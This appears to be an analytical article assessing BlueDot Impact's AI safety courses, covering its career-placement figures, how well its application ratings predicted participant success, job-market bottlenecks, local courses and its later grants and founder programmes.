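BlueDot's homepage gives a more recent career figure, saying that 25% of graduates find impactful roles within six months. In November 2026, BlueDot gave this figure alongside a total of more than 10,000 alumni. Together, the two figures don't establish that about 2,500 people have found such roles, because anyone who finished a course after late May had not yet had six months to find one, and BlueDot doesn't say which courses or years the 25% covers.

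The percentage also hasn't changed as the organisation has grown. In March 2026 BlueDot Impact's site still gave 25%, next to a figure of more than 6,000 alumni. The rate may have stayed the same, but it seems more likely that BlueDot calculated it once and didn't update it. BlueDot doesn't appear to have published a method, and none of the titles in its *Sitemap* (2026), a list of that year's blog posts, suggests one.

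The newer figure can't be compared with the 36% from the 2022 intake either. Erwan looked at everyone who had received an offer, about two years later, and counted only roughly full-time work on AI safety. The newer figure covers graduates after six months, and "impactful roles" could include biosecurity jobs, short fellowships, part-time work or projects that BlueDot funds.

How BlueDot collected the data could make an even bigger difference. Suppose 1,000 people graduate, 200 answer a survey and 50 of those report an impactful role. BlueDot could correctly say that 25% of respondents reported an impactful role, but it would know of such roles for only 5% of graduates.

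For readers to interpret the claim, BlueDot would have to publish how it defines a graduate and an impactful role, which courses it included, how many graduates it traced, and how many already had such a role, or an offer of one, when they started. Even then, the 25% could include graduates who would have found a role without the course. To estimate how many of the roles were due to the course, BlueDot would need to know how many similar applicants found one within the same six months without taking it.

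## Whom the courses select, and whether the field needs more graduates

After the summer 2021 programme, Erwan was unsure whether future rounds should take as many people as possible, perhaps over a thousand a year, or only the applicants most likely to contribute to AI safety research. He also wondered whether organisers could identify those applicants accurately. The 2021 application form asked vague, open questions, which some people answered in a single sentence, and he thought he had probably rejected good candidates because their answers were short.

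In 2024, BlueDot was still debating whom to admit. Jones described the choice as one between making sure that everyone good could take the course and having only good people on it. The worst mistake is rejecting someone good on the first view and admitting someone weak on the second. BlueDot hadn't really had to choose, because the number of facilitators limited the number of places.

### How well the ratings predicted success

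For the March 2024 alignment course, Jones compared participants whose applications staff had rated "strong yes" with all the other participants.

| Outcome | Rated "strong yes" | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator named them as especially promising | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). If the ratings were unrelated to the facilitators' choices, a gap at least that large would still appear about 4% of the time. But Jones made three comparisons, and three independent tests have about a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive. Facilitators also varied in how readily they named people, and they may have responded to the same things as the staff who read the applications, such as enthusiasm or clear speaking about the field.

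Top-rated participants were often keener but also busier, and Jones suspected that these tendencies cancelled out in the other comparisons. There were too few participants to test this. If 100 of the roughly 300 participants had the top rating, their true rate of high-quality projects could plausibly be anywhere from 6 percentage points below the others' to 10 above it.

The comparison also covered only accepted applicants. Staff had already turned down the applicants they rated lowest, so the ratings may separate strong applicants from weak ones better than they rank those BlueDot accepted. The ratings also missed some promising people. Besides the promising rejected applicants he found in 2024, Jones later told an organiser of local groups that he had met others he was excited about, many of whom were bad at written applications. BlueDot often accepted people on their third or fourth attempt,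 after they had improved.

Jones also looked at "strong participants", defined as those who submitted a high-quality project, were singled out by a facilitator, or had an application rated "strong yes". He found that 20% of them had been borderline applicants, rated "neutral", compared with 25% of everyone on the course, and took this as a sign that the ratings had some predictive power. The comparison is partly circular, because a "strong yes" rating was enough to count someone as a strong participant.

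But the comparison can't show whether the ratings worked, because the definition of a strong participant would produce such a gap even if the ratings predicted nothing. Suppose 300 people take a course, of whom 100 are rated "strong yes" and 75 "neutral", and 20% of people at every rating do well. All 100 top-rated people count as strong, along with the 40 others who do well, 15 of whom were rated "neutral". Neutral applicants make up 25% of the course but only 11% of the strong participants.

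### Career stage and referrals

Professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average, undergraduates 5.9 and high-school students 4.5. BlueDot had admitted only a few high-school students and had tried to pick committed ones. About half of the gap between professionals and undergraduates came from people who never turned up. Among those who attended at least once, professionals averaged 8.5 sessions and undergraduates 7.6.

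PhD students were the most likely to submit a high-quality project, with 27% doing so. Postdocs and professors were the least likely, at 6%, though they might be expected to do as well as PhD students. Jones didn't give the size of either group, but 6% could be one person out of 17.

He also compared people by how they had heard about the course. Sources included LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people in AI safety, and Rational Animations, a YouTube channel.

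| Source | Applicants accepted | Results among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 63% | 30% submitted a high-quality project |
| 80,000 Hours | 58% | 16% submitted a high-quality project |
| Rational Animations | 15% | 45% missed at most one session; 9% dropped out |
| LinkedIn advertisements | 14% | 33% missed at most one session; 33% dropped out; no high-quality projects |

Some of these groups were probably tiny. The Rational Animations percentages, for example, would fit a group of 11 people, with five counted in one percentage and one in the other. Jones warned that few participants had come through LinkedIn. With so many groups and several outcomes for each, some large differences would appear by chance.

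The acceptance rates are better evidence of BlueDot's preferences. Staff didn't consider how applicants had heard about the course when rating applications, unless an applicant mentioned it in an answer. Jones thought applicants from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours did well partly because they already shared BlueDot's way of thinking about AI safety and had considered how they might contribute. About 60% of accepted participants had come on someone's recommendation, including 20% from the effective altruism community. Selecting applicants for a clear plan to enter the field will tend to favour people who already know others in it. In the Into AI Safety podcast episode *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025), Ang, BlueDot's first hire, discussed its efforts to counter elitism and echo chambers.

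For the next round, Jones planned to favour PhD students as well as professionals, give undergraduates lower priority and ask high-school students for more evidence of commitment. He also planned to use writing quality to decide borderline cases, because every application he had reviewed from a strong participant was clear. This is weak evidence, because clear communication was one of the criteria for a high-quality project.

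Jones decided against using an applicant's country in selection. Of the strong participants whose country BlueDot knew, 94% came from countries with an average GDP per person above $20,000, compared with 81% of the others. He thought that using this would be unfair, and that the cause of the difference might be something BlueDot could address directly, such as poor internet connections.

### Graduates, jobs and mentors

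A common criticism of BlueDot's courses is that they introduce more people to AI safety when the bottleneck is at a later stage on the way to a job in the field. Erwan saw the problem in 2021, when he planned to tell participants that technical AI safety was unlikely to be the best career for all of them, partly because there were so few jobs.

Some evidence suggests that the later stages are crowded. In recent interviews with seven employers and recruiters and 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety, one organisation reported 670 applications for a single job. For seven of the professionals, carrying on no longer felt sustainable. Most of the 18 had come forward after an earlier article on hiring problems, so they were probably more frustrated than the average applicant. Some also described employers who would rather leave a job open for months than risk hiring the wrong person,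 which suggests that more applicants wouldn't necessarily fill the vacancies.

BlueDot Impact says the shortage of people depends on the job. In its notice for a 2026 event, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, it said that research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants while other jobs often attract only a few. It wanted more programme managers, operations staff and founders. It also asked more than ten AI safety organisations what they needed most, and summed up their answers as "people who can hit the ground running". An introductory course can help experienced managers move into the field, but it can't give students that experience. The survey therefore supports BlueDot's preference for professionals better than it supports training more people in general.

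Graduates who want research jobs may first need technical training. Bernardi accepted that a course of about five hours a week for eight weeks couldn't teach machine learning to undergraduates who didn't already have the skills. A 14-week programme in Sydney and Melbourne tried to provide this training in 2025 through full-day Saturday sessions. Of its 21 participants, 19 finished, and three soon found part-time AI safety work through their projects. The programme cost about A$900 per person, with volunteers doing much of the organising.

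People also disagree about what limits the number of jobs. In a 2025 discussion of BlueDot, an organiser of local groups argued that the field was short of mentors and managers, while a researcher thought it was mainly short of money. Money has since become easier to find. The *AI safety funder bulletin* projected that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) would raise its annual funding from $400 million in 2025 to $1 billion in 2026. The extra money can pay for new jobs fairly quickly, but people take longer to gain enough experience to supervise the new staff.

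### Local courses

The same organiser had another complaint, about the field's attitude to BlueDot rather than BlueDot itself. People who proposed an AI safety course for their own city or university kept hearing "Why not just send people to BlueDot?", even from grantmakers. He thought this discouraged work the field needed. In March 2025 BlueDot was accepting 28% of applicants to its alignment course and 47% to its governance course, and anyone who missed a deadline might wait months for the next round. A local group, which is how BlueDot itself started, could take some of these people, introduce them to others nearby and give its organisers experience they could use elsewhere.

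He still thought most people should send newcomers to BlueDot unless a suitable local group existed, and that a student group shouldn't put a professional over 30 in a cohort of undergraduates. He also acknowledged that a central organisation could run courses more efficiently, although one volunteer network had supported about 400 participants for little more than the price of a Zoom subscription.

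Erwan replied in the comments that he agreed with much of this. He wrote that BlueDot was a six-person team doing something narrow, and that nobody should avoid a project because BlueDot was already doing it. He wanted a rival that would push BlueDot to improve. Someone who had worked for a local group and as a BlueDot facilitator thought that groups at top universities or in cities such as London and Washington were the most likely to compete with BlueDot on impact per dollar.

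Another commenter suggested comparing the two by how many extra years of research each produced per dollar, adjusted for quality. Nobody in the discussion knew of an estimate that covered both. BlueDot's published evaluations can't provide one either, because they don't follow people who took a local course instead.

### Which jobs count

Counting placements means counting every job in the field as a success. Some people in AI safety object to this when the employer is a frontier AI company (one that builds the most advanced models), because they think such companies create much of the risk.

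Clay's dataset gives a rough idea of how often this happens after fellowships. It covers 647 current and former participants in nine programmes, including MATS, that he thought could lead directly to a job. He estimated that 4.5% of the participants, or around 30 people, worked at frontier companies but weren't explicitly on a safety team. Those 30 could include people in policy, security or operations, so 4.5% isn't an estimate of how many were making AI more capable.

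The reader replied that the breakdown by company and role was critical to judging a programme's net effect. He added that the programme might be moving people in either direction, since some who joined frontier companies might have done so anyway. Clay offered to look again if the details mattered.

His figure can't be applied directly to BlueDot, whose courses are shorter and mostly reach people at an earlier stage. BlueDot names Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its alumni's employers but does not say how many of the alumni there work on safety. In a 2025 job advertisement, it said that around 1,000 graduates had "high-impact jobs" at organisations like these, without defining the term. In the follow-up of the 2022 intake, Erwan counted 123 people working on AI safety. BlueDot's 2024 appeal for funds described them as having "impactful AI safety roles", although he had not assessed the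 impact of their work.

Bernardi recalled that early critics of the courses feared that teaching people about artificial general intelligence would inspire some of them to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. He thought the concern was reasonable at the time, but he answered that most applicants wanted to work on safety, and that after ChatGPT the courses could add little to the attention AI was already getting. The first point covers only what people wanted when they applied, not which jobs they took later. The second is about publicity, and a course could still help someone get a job at a frontier company.

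### What alumni counts leave out

Bernardi also argued that education helps a new field in ways that are hard to count, and a tally of alumni with AI safety jobs would miss them. A curriculum gives people a shared picture of the problems, so they can disagree about them more productively. It also reveals topics that nobody has explained well. He said that people regularly told BlueDot its course had raised the level of conversation in job interviews at leading alignment organisations.

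Bernardi co-founded BlueDot and was offering his services as a course designer when he wrote this, so he had reasons to think well of courses. But the researcher who joined the 2025 discussion said he pointed newcomers to BlueDot's curriculum far more often than to the course, and thought the curriculum had become the default introduction to AI safety.

In 2024 BlueDot Impact estimated that about 100 student groups ran their own versions of its courses, including groups at Harvard, Oxford and Stanford. If each taught ten people a year, they would reach 1,000, more than BlueDot taught in 2023. BlueDot planned to offer the groups its course platform, partly to find out who was taking part, so it presumably had little data on participants before then.

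AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* follows BlueDot's curriculum over five Monday evenings in November and December 2026, with 10 to 12 people meeting in person. Its *Frontier AI Governance course* does the same over six Tuesdays. Some participants may take AI safety jobs without appearing in BlueDot's records.

Wide use also makes BlueDot's choice of content more important. If the curriculum is the default introduction, many newcomers may not hear about a subject it leaves out. A reader of Bernardi's essay noted that the alignment course had dropped agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, and was tempted to create a separate course on it. The uncounted effects are probably positive overall, but there is no good way to estimate their size.

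### From courses to founders and grants

In its 2024 appeal, BlueDot sought $5 million for 2024 to 2026, mainly to run more courses and develop new ones. The *Grants Database* of Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists a June 2025 grant to BlueDot of $25,649,888 over three years. The grant was for general support, so BlueDot didn't have to spend it on courses.

Later that year, BlueDot Impact wrote that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and that the field needed 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. It gave no calculation for the target, which would require the workforce to more than double every year. In an interview that BlueDot Impact published in October 2026, Erwan put the workforce at 2,000 to 3,000. Both figures are rough, but they don't suggest growth near that pace.

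BlueDot's plan for reaching the target relied partly on people who would start organisations and create jobs for others. It launched an AGI Strategy course with a $1 million fund, and attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million. It invited a handful to "incubator weeks", where they worked on ideas for new AI safety companies. It also began testing a startup studio, in which staff research a problem and then look for an experienced entrepreneur to solve it. They chose stockpiling protective equipment for pandemics as the first problem and interviewed more than 50 experts.

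This selection method is very different from the 2024 application form. BlueDot argued that past success is the best predictor of whether someone can build a company, so it looked for founders with a track record. They are easier to recognise than promising students but far rarer, and many would probably do well without BlueDot's help.

BlueDot's grants have grown quickly as well. It began with small rapid grants for costs such as computing, and in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* it extended them to events and community projects, with a limit of $10,000. By June 2026 it was offering up to $20,000 for these, and between $20,000 and $200,000 for people who wanted to change careers or start a project. By late November it had awarded $12.6 million. It also runs in-person programmes for people who have already decided to work on AI safety, and has moved its headquarters to San Francisco.

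BlueDot has used its evaluations to argue for more courses. In its 2024 appeal, it cited the follow-up of the 2022 intake as evidence that the courses led to careers. BlueDot bases its case for the startup studio on the size of the threats, the shortage of people working on them and the value of experienced founders, and cites no course evaluation. In its profile on a recruitment site, it explains the grants and job placements by saying that "training alone isn't enough", also without citing course results.
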